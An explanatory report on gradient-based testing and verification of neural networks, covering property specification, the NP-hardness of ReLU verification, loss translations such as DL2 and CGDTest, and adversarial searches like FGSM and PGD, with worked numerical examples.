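# Gradient-based testing of very large neural networks and its computational limits

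## What it means to test a network by its gradients

Gradient-based testing searches for inputs on which a neural network misbehaves. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple arithmetic, and its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training uses calculus to work out how a small change in each weight would change the network's error, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the error smaller. Gradient-based testing uses the same calculus but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input, step by step, towards something the network gets wrong. The method matters most for networks with more than a hundred million parameters, because the classic ways of proving a network free of some fault can slow down badly as networks grow.

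### Properties and counterexamples

A program can search for a network's mistakes only after someone has defined what counts as a mistake. This is hard for most tasks. Nobody can define mathematically what makes a picture a seven, for instance, so people train networks on examples instead. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls a proof of full correctness unrealistic for such tasks and uses narrower statements that can be made exact. Such a statement, called a property or specification, defines which outputs are allowed for which inputs.

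One plain property will do for nearly everything that follows. Take a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of scanned digits. The image has 28 by 28 pixels, so to the network it is a list of 784 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Call it c, and suppose the network labels it correctly. The property is that small changes leave the label alone:

for every image x with |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ 0.1 at every pixel i, label(x) = label(c).

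The images that meet the condition on the left form an L-infinity ball around c, which is a 784-dimensional cube. Researchers call this sort of property robustness. Other properties have the same form, such as the requirement that a loan decision not change when only the applicant's gender does.

A counterexample is an input in the allowed set on which the network breaks the property. Here it could be an image that differs from the original by at most 0.1 at every pixel but that the network labels as a 1. Testing, or falsification, means searching for such an image, while verification means proving that none exists in the cube.

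One counterexample refutes the property, and anybody can check it by running the network once and comparing pixels. A search that finds none shows only that the images it tried were not counterexamples. No search will try every image, since the cube's corners alone number 2⁷⁸⁴, which has 237 digits. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) explain that a tester who finds n failing inputs knows that at least n inputs fail, whereas someone worried about an attacker wants to know that at most n do. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". They also point out that a network may withstand a quick gradient attack but fail against a slower, more thorough one.

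### Rewriting the network for a solver

The classic way to prove a property of a network starts with a symbolic encoding, which rewrites the whole network as formulas or linear constraints. A solver, a general program for finding values that satisfy a set of constraints, then takes the encoding and the negation of the property, and searches for an x in the cube whose label is not 7. If it finds one, that x is a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the property holds.

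Most of a network fits this form easily. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, and a weighted sum is a linear equation. But the activation functions applied between these sums are not linear. Verification researchers have studied the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the most. It returns max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

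Consider a network with a single such unit, z = 2x₁ + x₂ and y = max(0, z), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so that z lies between −3 and 3. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode a ReLU with four linear inequalities and one extra variable a, which may only be 0 or 1. For this unit the inequalities are:

- y ≥ 0
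- y ≥ z
- y ≤ 3a
- y ≤ z + 3(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third lines force y to be exactly 0, and if a = 1, the second and fourth force it to be exactly z. The variable a therefore determines whether the unit is on or off, and everything else is linear.

Albarghouthi notes that the encoding's size grows only in proportion to the number of units and connections. Once every a has a value, solvers can handle the remaining linear problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But n units allow 2ⁿ ways of setting the a's, and a solver may have to go through all of them to establish that none gives a counterexample. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe this as the worst case for a naive encoding and add that they and others had met it in practice. The networks they wanted to verify, prototypes for an aircraft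 collision-avoidance system, had 300 ReLUs each, so the number of possible settings, 2³⁰⁰, has 91 digits.

Their own solver, Reluplex, did prove several properties of those networks. It first solves the linear part without the ReLU constraints, then splits units into on and off cases only where it must. A follow-up from the same group, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), explains that the bounds derived during solving often show that a unit can only be on, or only be off, over the whole input region, so the solver doesn't need to split it. A particular strategy may therefore have to explore 2ⁿ cases in the worst case, but this is not a proven minimum for every possible method.

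There is nonetheless a theorem behind the difficulty. Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether a counterexample exists for a ReLU network is NP-complete, and hence NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and a polynomial-time method for an NP-hard problem would give one for everything in the class. Nobody has found such a method. The proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, each of the form "this or that or the other", and asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU per clause is enough:

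1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This equals 0 when all three parts of the clause are false and 1 otherwise. The sum over all clauses can equal the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always quickly determine whether the output can reach that total would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The network's inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, so the construction needs an extra component to force each one to be exactly 0 or 1. The component that Katz and colleagues give does not do this, because an input of 0.5 also passes it. The lecture notes by Bollig (2026), *Verification of Neural Networks*, give a version that works: max(0, r − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − r) − 0.5 is zero only when r is 0 or 1.

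Bollig also distinguishes finding a counterexample, which is the aim of testing, from proving that none exists, which is the aim of verification. The first problem is NP-complete, and a single run of the network can check a proposed counterexample. The second is coNP-complete, and nobody knows a general form of short, quickly checkable evidence for coNP-complete problems.

*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification remains coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. The hardness also does not depend on finely tuned weights. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, adds a little random noise to every weight and shows that no exact verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network, provided that randomised algorithms cannot solve all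 NP problems quickly. Soltanalian notes that this result concerns worst-case networks and does not show that typical trained ones are hard to verify. These theorems explain why no exact solver is guaranteed to finish quickly, but they cannot be used to predict how long a solver will take on a particular network.

Encodings are also limited in the kinds of layer they can express. The sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, cannot be described exactly with linear pieces, so Albarghouthi covers the curve with boxes. A proof that uses the boxes is still valid, but a counterexample may be false, because the boxes include points that are not on the curve.

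### The input gradient

A gradient search runs the network on one actual image, where every ReLU is either on or off, so it never has to account for both settings.

The search minimizes a loss, a number that falls as the network comes closer to breaking the property. For the handwritten 7, the loss could be the network's score for "7" minus its highest score for any other digit, which turns negative when the label changes. The input gradient is the list of derivatives of this loss with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. Here it contains 784 numbers, one per pixel, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The search moves every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the step from the new image.

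Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, computes these derivatives in two passes. The forward pass runs the network on the image and stores the values in every layer. The backward pass starts from the loss and works towards the input using the chain rule, the calculus rule for functions applied one after another. At a weighted sum, it multiplies the derivatives by the same weights that the forward pass used. At a ReLU, it keeps the derivative if the unit was on and sets it to zero if the unit was off. During training, the algorithm also computes derivatives for the weights in each layer, which are then used to update the weights. An input gradient doesn't require those, but the backward pass must continue to the pixels. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all 784 pixels and takes an amount of computation comparable to running the network.

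In the one-unit network from before, z equals 1 at the input (1, −1), so the unit is on and the gradient of y is (2, 1). Raising x₁ by 0.01 therefore raises y by 0.02. At (−1, 1), z equals −1, so the unit is off and the gradient is (0, 0). A search trying to increase y from that point would have no direction to follow, although y is positive over half of the square of allowed inputs. Because the gradient describes the network only in the immediate neighbourhood of the current input, it takes little computation, but a search that relies on it can stall with a counterexample not far away.

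A counterexample from such a search is more reliable than a solver's proof in one respect. Solvers usually reason about exact real numbers, but computers run networks with rounded ones, and Albarghouthi cites work showing that a network verified in exact arithmetic may not be robust once rounding is taken into account. When a tester finds a bad image by running the network itself, the result already includes the effects of rounding.

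### Architecture-neutral testing

None of the steps above requires the network to be made of ReLUs. A method is architecture-neutral if it needs only to run the network and, for gradient methods, to differentiate it, without a method-specific rule for each kind of layer. Differentiation does require a derivative rule for every operation, but the libraries people use to train networks already contain those rules. In contrast, somebody has to write a symbolic encoding of a new kind of layer solely for verification.

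Gradient-based testing requires access to the network's weights, because backpropagation multiplies by them. Someone who can only send inputs to a commercial service and read the replies cannot compute an input gradient. The network's operations must also be differentiable, at least almost everywhere. The kink in a ReLU at zero does little harm, but rounding to the nearest whole number has a derivative of zero wherever the derivative exists, so no gradient passes back through it. Text raises a related difficulty, because words are discrete and cannot be changed by small amounts.

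The term comes from *CGDTest* (Nagisetty, Graves and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a gradient-based testing tool of that name. Existing gradient-based tools ran on almost any network, but most tested only for robustness inside a ball like the one around the 7. Solvers accepted much richer properties but could not handle large networks or unfamiliar layers. CGDTest was designed to let developers specify their own properties and to work on networks of real-world size and a wide variety of architectures, without first converting the network into a slow symbolic form. It does this by turning the developer's logical condition into a loss. In exchange, it gives up guarantees. The search may fail to find a suitable input even when one exists, and when time runs out the tool returns "incomplete".

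Nagisetty and colleagues ranked another family of methods between testing and solvers for scale and generality. They call it reachability, and this report calls it bound propagation. It computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on every value in the network for the whole cube of inputs at once, much as the range of z above followed from the ranges of x₁ and x₂. They ranked testing clearly ahead on scale, but results from 2026 have narrowed that lead.

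Another approach is sampling, in which the tester runs the network on randomly drawn inputs to estimate how often it fails. The estimate applies only to inputs drawn the same way, so it does not cover inputs that an attacker chooses deliberately.

A method is sound if it never reports a false property as true, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Solver-based verification is both sound and complete for networks it can encode exactly. Bound propagation on its own is sound but not complete, because its bounds may be too loose to give an answer. Gradient search is trivially sound, because it never reports any property as true, but it is not complete. Sampling has a small, stated chance of being wrong.

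| Family | What it needs from the network | What answer it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Solver-based verification | The weights, and an exact symbolic encoding of every layer | A counterexample or a proof that none exists, unless time runs out first |
| Bound propagation | The weights, and a rule for each kind of layer that carries guaranteed limits through it | A proof that no counterexample exists, or "undecided" |
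| Gradient search | The weights, and operations that are differentiable almost everywhere | A counterexample, or nothing |
| Sampling | Only the ability to run it on chosen inputs | A counterexample if a sample happens to hit one; otherwise an upper limit on the failure rate, at a stated confidence |

The families can also work together. Nagisetty and colleagues planned to use their search as one component of a complete verifier. If the search found a counterexample early, the solver would not have to look for a proof that does not exist.

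## Turning a property into a loss that can be minimised

The loss for the handwritten 7 was the difference between two scores. Other properties combine several conditions, and working out a new loss for each property would be slow and error-prone. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) gives a short list of rules for mechanically turning a logical condition into a constraint loss, a non-negative number that is zero exactly when the condition holds.

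### The translation rules

Consider a small network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose its developer wants f to stay below 1.5 whenever x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.8. The search looks for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies the negation of this property, "x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.8 and f ≥ 1.5". DL2 translates such conditions into a loss with three main rules.

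| Condition | Loss |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| A and B | loss of A + loss of B |
| A or B | loss of A × loss of B |

Here a and b can be any functions of the network's inputs, internal values or outputs, as long as they are differentiable almost everywhere.

At the point (0.5, 0.5), the sum x₁ + x₂ is 1, which is 0.2 too high, and the network's output f is 0.5, which is 1.0 too low, so the loss is 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2. If the condition had "or" in place of "and", the loss would be 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2. At (0.78, 0), the inputs sum to 0.78 and f is 1.56, so both parts of the condition hold, the "and" loss is zero, and the point is a counterexample. All the counterexamples lie in a thin triangle around this point that covers 1/1,200 of the square.

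The loss is zero exactly when the condition holds. For the condition a ≤ b, the loss is max(0, a − b), which is zero if a ≤ b and positive otherwise. Losses are added for "and" and multiplied for "or". Since no loss is negative, a sum is zero only if every loss in it is zero, and a product is zero only if at least one is. Longer conditions combine shorter ones with "and" and "or", so their losses are also zero exactly when they hold.

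DL2 handles "not" by rewriting the condition until no "not" remains. For example, "not (A and B)" becomes "not A or not B", and "not a ≤ b" becomes b < a. DL2 has no separate rule for computing the loss of "not A" from the loss of A, because the loss of A is zero whenever A holds, however far the input is from breaking it.

This rewriting often produces strict inequalities. DL2 treats a < b as "a ≤ b and a ≠ b". The loss for a ≠ b is a positive constant ξ if the two numbers are equal and zero otherwise. This term has no useful gradient, but it affects the total loss only when a and b are exactly equal. According to *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023), the value of ξ has little influence in practice.

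Rounding makes the boundary less clear-cut than it is in theory. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, used to accept counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance. Two contradictory answers could therefore both count as correct, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, because the relaxed problem might have a counterexample when the original had none. Since 2026, the input must meet its limits exactly. If the outputs meet theirs only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

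### From soft logic to CGDTest

An earlier version of the rule for a ≤ b appears in probabilistic soft logic (PSL), a framework for reasoning about uncertain relationships in which statements have truth values between 0 and 1. *A Short Introduction to Probabilistic Soft Logic* (Kimmig, Bach and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a rule that people tend to vote like their spouses. Suppose "A and B are married" has the value 1, "A votes for the party" has 0.9 and "B votes for the party" has 0.3. PSL computes the "and" of two values x and y as max(0, x + y − 1), so the "if" part of the rule has the value 0.9. The rule is fully satisfied when its "if" part is no truer than its "then" part. Otherwise, its "distance to satisfaction" is the difference between the two, here 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

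PSL takes its formulas for "and" and "or" from the many-valued logic of Jan Łukasiewicz. Fischer and colleagues showed that these formulas can stop a gradient search before it finds a solution. Suppose the search must find the point where x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. PSL's "and" gives max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is zero wherever the inputs sum to 1 or less. At (0.2, 0.2) the gradient is therefore (0, 0), and a search that starts there cannot move. DL2's loss is |x₁ − 1| + |x₂ − 1|, whose gradient at the same point is (−1, −1), so gradient descent raises both inputs.

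Nagisetty and colleagues state that the next tool, CGDTest, uses the Łukasiewicz formulas, but the rules in their appendix are DL2's, with a sum for "and" and a product for "or". Guanting Pan's 2023 report on the tool's implementation, *CGDTest: A Testing Tool for Deep Neural Network*, lists the same rules.

The difference matters most for "or". If loss means one minus truth value, the Łukasiewicz "and" differs from DL2's sum only in being capped at 1. But the Łukasiewicz "or" becomes max(0, loss of A + loss of B − 1). With losses of 0.5 and 0.2 this is zero, although neither condition holds. A tool that used it could therefore report false counterexamples.

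DL2 can train networks, which is another way Nagisetty and colleagues distinguish it from CGDTest, but it also has a query language for the same task as CGDTest's, finding inputs that meet a stated condition. Fischer and colleagues tried 18 kinds of query on networks for five image datasets, with a limit of two minutes each. DL2 usually found a solution, mostly within 40 seconds, including on ResNet-50, a classifier with about 25 million parameters. Nobody knows whether the unsolved queries have solutions. CGDTest therefore seems to contribute less by translating properties into losses than by using the translation to test larger networks and a wider range of properties.

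A failed search does not prove that no counterexample exists, but CGDTest's team treated some failed searches as proofs when it entered VNN-COMP in 2022, because the competition had no category for tools that cannot prove anything. Pan explains that the tool declared that no counterexample existed if the lowest loss it found was above a chosen threshold. This made CGDTest unsound in this mode. Pan acknowledges that it could give wrong answers, and the organisers penalised it for three on one set of image classifiers.

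### Writing properties as losses

**Label change in an L-infinity ball.** For an original image c and a radius ε, a counterexample x must satisfy "no pixel differs from c by more than ε, and label(x) ≠ label(c)". Nagisetty and colleagues write the loss as:

max(0, maxᵢ |xᵢ − cᵢ| − ε) + η · [label(x) = label(c)]

The square brackets equal 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't, and η is a constant, which they set to 0.5. (They give the radius as 0.2 in the main text and 0.02 in the appendix, which are very different tests.)

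This loss is correct but hard to minimise. The label term is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient can't be used to find a change to the input that would change the label. CGDTest instead gets a search direction from a separate, ordinary classification loss, which pulls the network's output towards a chosen label. In the distance term, only the pixel that differs most contributes to the gradient, which is a milder problem. DL2 avoids it by writing the ball as one condition per pixel and adding up the losses, so every pixel outside its limit contributes.

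**The disguised property.** Here the true label must come second. Nagisetty and colleagues imagine someone in disguise at an airport, whom a face recognition system ranks as the second most likely match. They leave out the loss "for brevity", but it follows from the rules. Write s with a subscript for the network's score for a label, and y for the true label. Some other label j must beat y, and y must beat all the rest. Ignoring ties, this gives:

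∏ⱼ [ max(0, s_y − s_j) + Σₖ max(0, s_k − s_y) ]

The product runs over every label j except y, and the sum runs over every label k except y and j. Suppose there are three labels, and the true one scores 3 while the others score 2 and 1. The two factors are then 1 and 2, so the loss is 2. If the score of 2 rises to 3.5, its factor becomes zero, which makes the loss zero.

The condition does not limit how far the image can be from the original. Nagisetty and colleagues argue that an image on which the true label still ranks second is in some sense similar to the original. That is a weak guarantee, since the network might also rank "7" second on random noise. A tester who wants a recognisable 7 would need to add a limit on that distance.

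**The flow property.** An image can also change because its pixels move, as when the camera angle on a roadblock changes. Even a slight shift can change many pixel values a lot, so an L-infinity ball describes such changes badly. The flow property instead limits a measure of local distortion, which is low when neighbouring pixels move together. Its loss is the same as the ball's, except that this measure replaces the pixel distance.

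**Individual fairness.** This property requires a network to treat similar people similarly, so a counterexample is a pair of similar people who get different labels. The difficulty lies in defining "similar". Nagisetty and colleagues use a distance learned from data. They train simple classifiers to predict protected attributes such as gender, find the directions in the data that those classifiers rely on, and ignore differences along those directions. If P is the operation that removes them, the loss is:

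max(0, (x − x′) · P(x − x′) − δ) + η · [label(x) = label(x′)]

A lender might describe each loan applicant by two numbers, one for income and one that strongly predicts gender. Two applicants who differ by 0.1 on income and by 3 on the other number have a squared distance of 0.01, because P removes the second difference. If the network approves one and rejects the other, the pair counts as unfair for any δ of at least 0.01. This result depends on how distance is defined, and Nagisetty and colleagues note that choosing a good definition may require a subject expert.

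### Folding the property into the network

A tester can also build the property into the network and then run an existing attack on the result. *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) does this with a tool called DNNF, which turns each property into a question about a change of label, which is what existing attacks look for.

DNNF first negates the property and rewrites it as a list of alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative is a set of linear inequalities joined by "and". It then builds a separate network for each alternative, in three parts:

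1. A new first layer stretches inputs between 0 and 1 to the range that the property allows.
2. The original network runs as before, and its inputs are carried along next to its outputs, so that the property can refer to both.
3. Two new layers at the end check the inequalities. The first has one ReLU per inequality, which computes how far the inequality is from holding. The second adds these numbers up and compares the total with a constant zero.

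The enlarged network is a classifier with two labels, "no violation" if the total is positive and "violation" if it is zero. For the two-input example, the new ReLUs compute max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.8) and max(0, 1.5 − f), and at (0.5, 0.5) they add up to 1.2. This equals DL2's constraint loss, but the network's own layers compute it. The two methods differ mainly in how they treat "or", since DNNF runs a separate search for each alternative instead of multiplying their losses.

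DNNF replaces a strict inequality a < b with a ≤ b′, where b′ is the largest number below b that the computer can represent.

Shriver and colleagues illustrate the method with DroNet, a network that steers a drone from camera images and estimates the probability of a collision. One property requires the steering angle to stay within 5 degrees of straight ahead whenever that probability is at most 0.1. The drone can violate this by steering too far left or too far right, so DNNF builds two networks, one for each direction. On ten similar properties, two standard gradient attacks found violations of all ten. The verifiers in the comparison found none because they did not support DroNet's architecture. On 100 problems for two self-driving car networks, the verifiers found 33 violations. The attacks and a random tester together found 82, including those 33.

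These verifiers date from 2019 or earlier, and some current ones support architectures like DroNet's. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for the claim that the reduction works than for the claim that verifiers cannot handle such networks.

DNNF accepts only linear inequalities, so it can handle the L-infinity ball and the disguised property, which becomes nine networks for ten digits. It cannot handle the fairness distance, which involves squares, or the flow measure, but DL2's rules allow both.

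In 2026 Shriver entered a successor called Agate in VNN-COMP, where it came last of 13 tools. Agate combines all the alternatives into a single network, then runs a simple gradient attack alongside a method that tries to prove the property. In an account reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, Shriver describes Agate as an early version that could not yet read strict inequalities and had a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether combining the alternatives is a good idea.

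### Where the translation breaks down

A loss that is zero exactly where the condition holds can still guide the search poorly elsewhere. One common cause is that its terms have different scales. At (0.5, 0.5) in the two-input example, the gradient of the "and" loss is (−1, 2), so the search raises x₁ and lowers x₂ twice as fast, which brings both parts of the condition closer to holding. If the developer writes f ≥ 1.5 as the equivalent 100f ≥ 150, the gradient becomes (−199, 101). The search then raises x₁ about twice as fast as it lowers x₂, so the sum of the inputs, which was already too high, increases.

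Fischer and colleagues encountered this problem when they added a pixel distance to a network's raw score. They removed simple limits on the input, such as an L-infinity ball, from the loss and had the search move the input back inside the ball after each step. CGDTest keeps such limits in the loss, although Nagisetty and colleagues suggest that separate weights for the constraint loss and the classification loss might help.

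Products cause a different problem, because their gradient can nearly vanish when several factors are small. Each factor's gradient is multiplied by all the other factors. For example, "the label is not 7" means that at least one of the nine other digits scores higher than 7. If 7 leads each of them by 0.1, the product of the nine losses is one billionth, and the gradient is tiny too. With the thousand labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, there are 999 factors. If each is 0.5, their product is about 10⁻³⁰¹, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. That zero would be mistaken for a counterexample.

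Taking the smallest loss instead of the product avoids this, and it gives the same score difference that served for the handwritten 7. But then only the closest alternative affects the gradient, even if another would be easier to reach in the end. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, cite a theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas that no way of combining two numbers has all three of the following features:

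- Combining a number with itself gives the same number back.
- The grouping doesn't matter when there are more than two numbers.
- Improving either number always improves the result.

The minimum lacks the last feature. DL2's sum lacks the first, so a developer who accidentally states a condition twice doubles its weight.

Flinkow and colleagues propose a smooth version of the minimum for "or":

−(1/p) · log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb))

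Both alternatives always affect the gradient, and their shares add up to 1, so the gradient doesn't vanish as it can with a product. As p grows, the formula approaches the ordinary minimum. But a loss of zero no longer marks the point where the condition starts to hold. With losses of 0.2 and 1.0 and p = 1, the result is about −0.17, although neither alternative holds.

A verifier could prove robustness for 46% of MNIST cases when small image classifiers were trained with the new logic, and for at most about 10% when they were trained with DL2, though results varied widely between runs. These experiments concern training, so they only suggest that the smooth version would also help a search over inputs.

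Some of the same researchers question DL2's main guarantee, that the loss is zero exactly when a condition holds. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) argues that this guarantee is of little use because the loss never reaches zero in practice. The objection is fair for training, where the loss covers many inputs at once, but weaker for testing. A search needs only one input, and in the two-input example the loss is exactly zero across the whole triangle of counterexamples.

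No choice of formula helps if nobody can express the property in numbers, as with "the answer is honest". An answer's honesty depends on how it relates to what the system represents as true, and there is no agreed formula for that in terms of the network's inputs, inner values and outputs. A tester could train a second network to score honesty and include its score in the loss, since the rules allow any differentiable quantity. But the search would then look for answers with low scores, and some of those would be honest answers that the second network had misjudged.

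The same difficulty arises even with handwritten digits. One of Fischer and colleagues' queries uses an image generator set to draw a 1, and searches for a drawing that a classifier labels as a 7. If the search succeeds, the classifier may have made a mistake, or the generator may have drawn a 7. The loss is zero in both cases, so somebody has to look at the picture to tell which happened.

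## How the search for a counterexample runs

Once a property has become a loss, a program can look for a counterexample by lowering that loss. Nearly every gradient search repeats the same few operations:

1. Choose a starting point in the allowed set, such as the original image or a random point close to it.
2. Run the network on the current input and compute the loss.
3. Stop if the input is a counterexample.
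4. Run the backward pass to obtain the input gradient.
5. Move the input a short way in a direction that lowers the loss.
6. If the input has left the allowed set, bring it back in, then return to step 2.
7. After a fixed number of moves without success, restart from a new point or give up.

Methods differ mainly in the loss they use, how far they move the input each time, and whether they do step 6 at all.

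### One signed step

The simplest method makes a single move. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. For an original image c and an L-infinity ball of radius ε, it computes

x = c − ε · sign(∇L(c))

Here ∇L(c) is the input gradient at c, and "sign" replaces each of its entries with +1, −1 or 0. Every pixel with a nonzero derivative therefore changes by the full ε, however small that derivative is. The original formula has a plus because its loss is the network's training error, which an attacker wants to raise.

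Ignoring the derivatives' sizes suits the L-infinity ball because the ball limits each pixel separately, so moving one pixel less doesn't allow another to move more. Suppose a score is a plain weighted sum of the 784 pixels of the handwritten 7, and every weight has size m. With ε = 0.1, moving every pixel by ε in its best direction changes the score by 78.4m. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the total is typically about 2.8m, 28 times smaller. Goodfellow and colleagues used this kind of argument to explain why changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the output, and why random noise rarely has the same effect.

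For a classifier that is a weighted sum followed by a threshold, FGSM finds the worst point in the ball exactly. On one such classifier, which distinguished 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25. For a deeper network the step is only a guess, because the gradient may change within a distance of ε from c. It still worked well on the networks of 2014, one of which mislabelled 89.4% of the digits that FGSM had altered.

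Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the best possible change. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) treats FGSM as a minimum check that a network must pass before anyone can consider it robust.

### Many steps and a projection

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller signed steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual test of robustness. With the sign again chosen to lower the loss, the update is

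xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns the nearest point in the allowed set. For an L-infinity ball, the projection only has to clip each pixel to its own range. If a pixel starts at 0.95 and ε is 0.1, its value must stay between 0.85 and 1, so when a step takes it to 1.02, clipping sets it back to 1.

The network from the previous section, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), is small enough to search by hand. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Leave out the limit on their sum for now and look only for f ≥ 1.5. The loss is max(0, 1.5 − f), so lowering it means raising f. With signed steps of 0.25, two different starting points give:

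| | First search | f | Second search | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0.1, 0.6) | 0.5 |
| After one step | (0.75, 0.25) | 1.25 | (0, 0.85) | 0.85 |
| After two steps | (1, 0) | 2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

At (0.5, 0.5), the first ReLU is active. The second has an input of exactly 0, where software normally sets the derivative to 0. The gradient of f is therefore (2, −1), so the search raises x₁ and lowers x₂, and finds a counterexample two steps later.

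At (0.1, 0.6) only the second ReLU is on, and the gradient of f is (−1, 1). The first step would take x₁ to −0.15, but the projection sets it to 0. The second step ends at the corner (0, 1), where f is 1. Every further step points out of the square, and the projection returns the input to the same corner. This search therefore never finds the counterexample, although it began with the same loss as the first search.

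### Local optima, restarts and noise

The corner (0, 1) is a local optimum, a point that no small allowed change can improve. The counterexamples fill a triangle on the other side of the square, with corners at (0.75, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.5). To reach the triangle, the search would first have to lower f, but it always moves in the direction of higher f.

The usual remedy is to restart the search from another random point. In this example, the search fails from any starting point where x₂ is at least twice x₁. These points make up a quarter of the square, so one random start fails with probability 1/4, and five independent starts all fail about once in a thousand tries. A program can process a batch of starting points together instead of one after another, as CGDTest does. Nagisetty and colleagues choose random starting points that already meet the limits on the input.

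For a real network, nobody knows what share of starting points leads to a counterexample, or whether one exists. A hundred failed restarts therefore can't be converted into a probability that the property holds.

Another remedy is to add a little random noise to the input during the search. This can free the search from a shallow local optimum or a flat spot such as (0, 0), where both ReLUs have a derivative of zero. It won't help at (0, 1) unless the noise is large, since one of the inputs has to change by at least a third before the gradient leads to the counterexamples. Nagisetty and colleagues also add what they call "carefully crafted" noise, but they give no formula for it. They cite a paper on "gradient surgery", a method for training one network on several tasks.

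Mądry and colleagues tested how much local optima hurt the search on real images by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places, about as far apart as random points in the ball, but their final losses were very similar. In the two-input example, by contrast, one local optimum is twice as high as the other. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no method that relies only on gradients would find much better points than PGD, but they acknowledged that such points might exist in isolated places that PGD rarely reaches.

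In December 2025, researchers compared gradient searches with a search that uses a solver. They generated random ReLU networks and looked for the input that gave each network's highest output. The networks had 10, 100 or 1,000 inputs, between two and eight layers, and 100, 1,000 or 10,000 units per layer, so the largest had hundreds of millions of weights. The researchers tested 20 networks of each of the 36 sizes, with two hours per run. The solver-based search, SimplexWalk, solves a linear optimization problem at every step. They chose it because it had scaled better than giving the whole problem to the commercial solver Gurobi or taking steps with a mixed-integer solver.

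SimplexWalk outperformed the gradient searches on the three smallest combinations of depth and width, and it did better relative to them when it had more time. Its steps take longer, but each tends to achieve more. The gradient searches did better on larger networks. Adding random perturbations to plain projected gradient steps improved the results, though by less at a width of 10,000. Another version also lengthened any step that was very short compared with the region in which the network is linear. This helped most on networks with six or eight layers and at least 100 inputs.

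The comparison supports the claim that steps requiring little computation are an advantage as networks grow. But it measured only which method found the highest output, and none of the methods could show how much higher the true maximum was. Random networks may also have different local optima from trained ones.

### Replacing the projection with a second gradient

The CGD update, which CGDTest uses, has no projection. It adds two gradients together:

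x ← x − α · (∇L_constraint(x) + ∇L_class(x))

L_constraint is the constraint loss, and L_class is the classification loss for the label the tester wants. The formula uses the gradients themselves, not just their signs, so steps are longer where the losses are steeper. CGDTest stops when the constraint loss is zero and the network assigns the intended label. Nagisetty and colleagues also suggest accepting a constraint loss below some small bound if the tester only needs inputs that mostly meet the constraint.

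They contrast this with PGD, saying that its projection comes after gradient descent "has been completed", but in Mądry and colleagues' formula it follows every step. The difference is that PGD enforces the limits on the input throughout the search, whereas CGD only penalises inputs for exceeding them.

The two-input network has no labels, so max(0, 1.5 − f) replaces the classification loss. The constraint loss is the distance by which each input falls outside the range from 0 to 1. With α = 0.25, CGD moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.25) in one step. At that point, f is 1.75, so CGD has found a counterexample sooner than PGD did.

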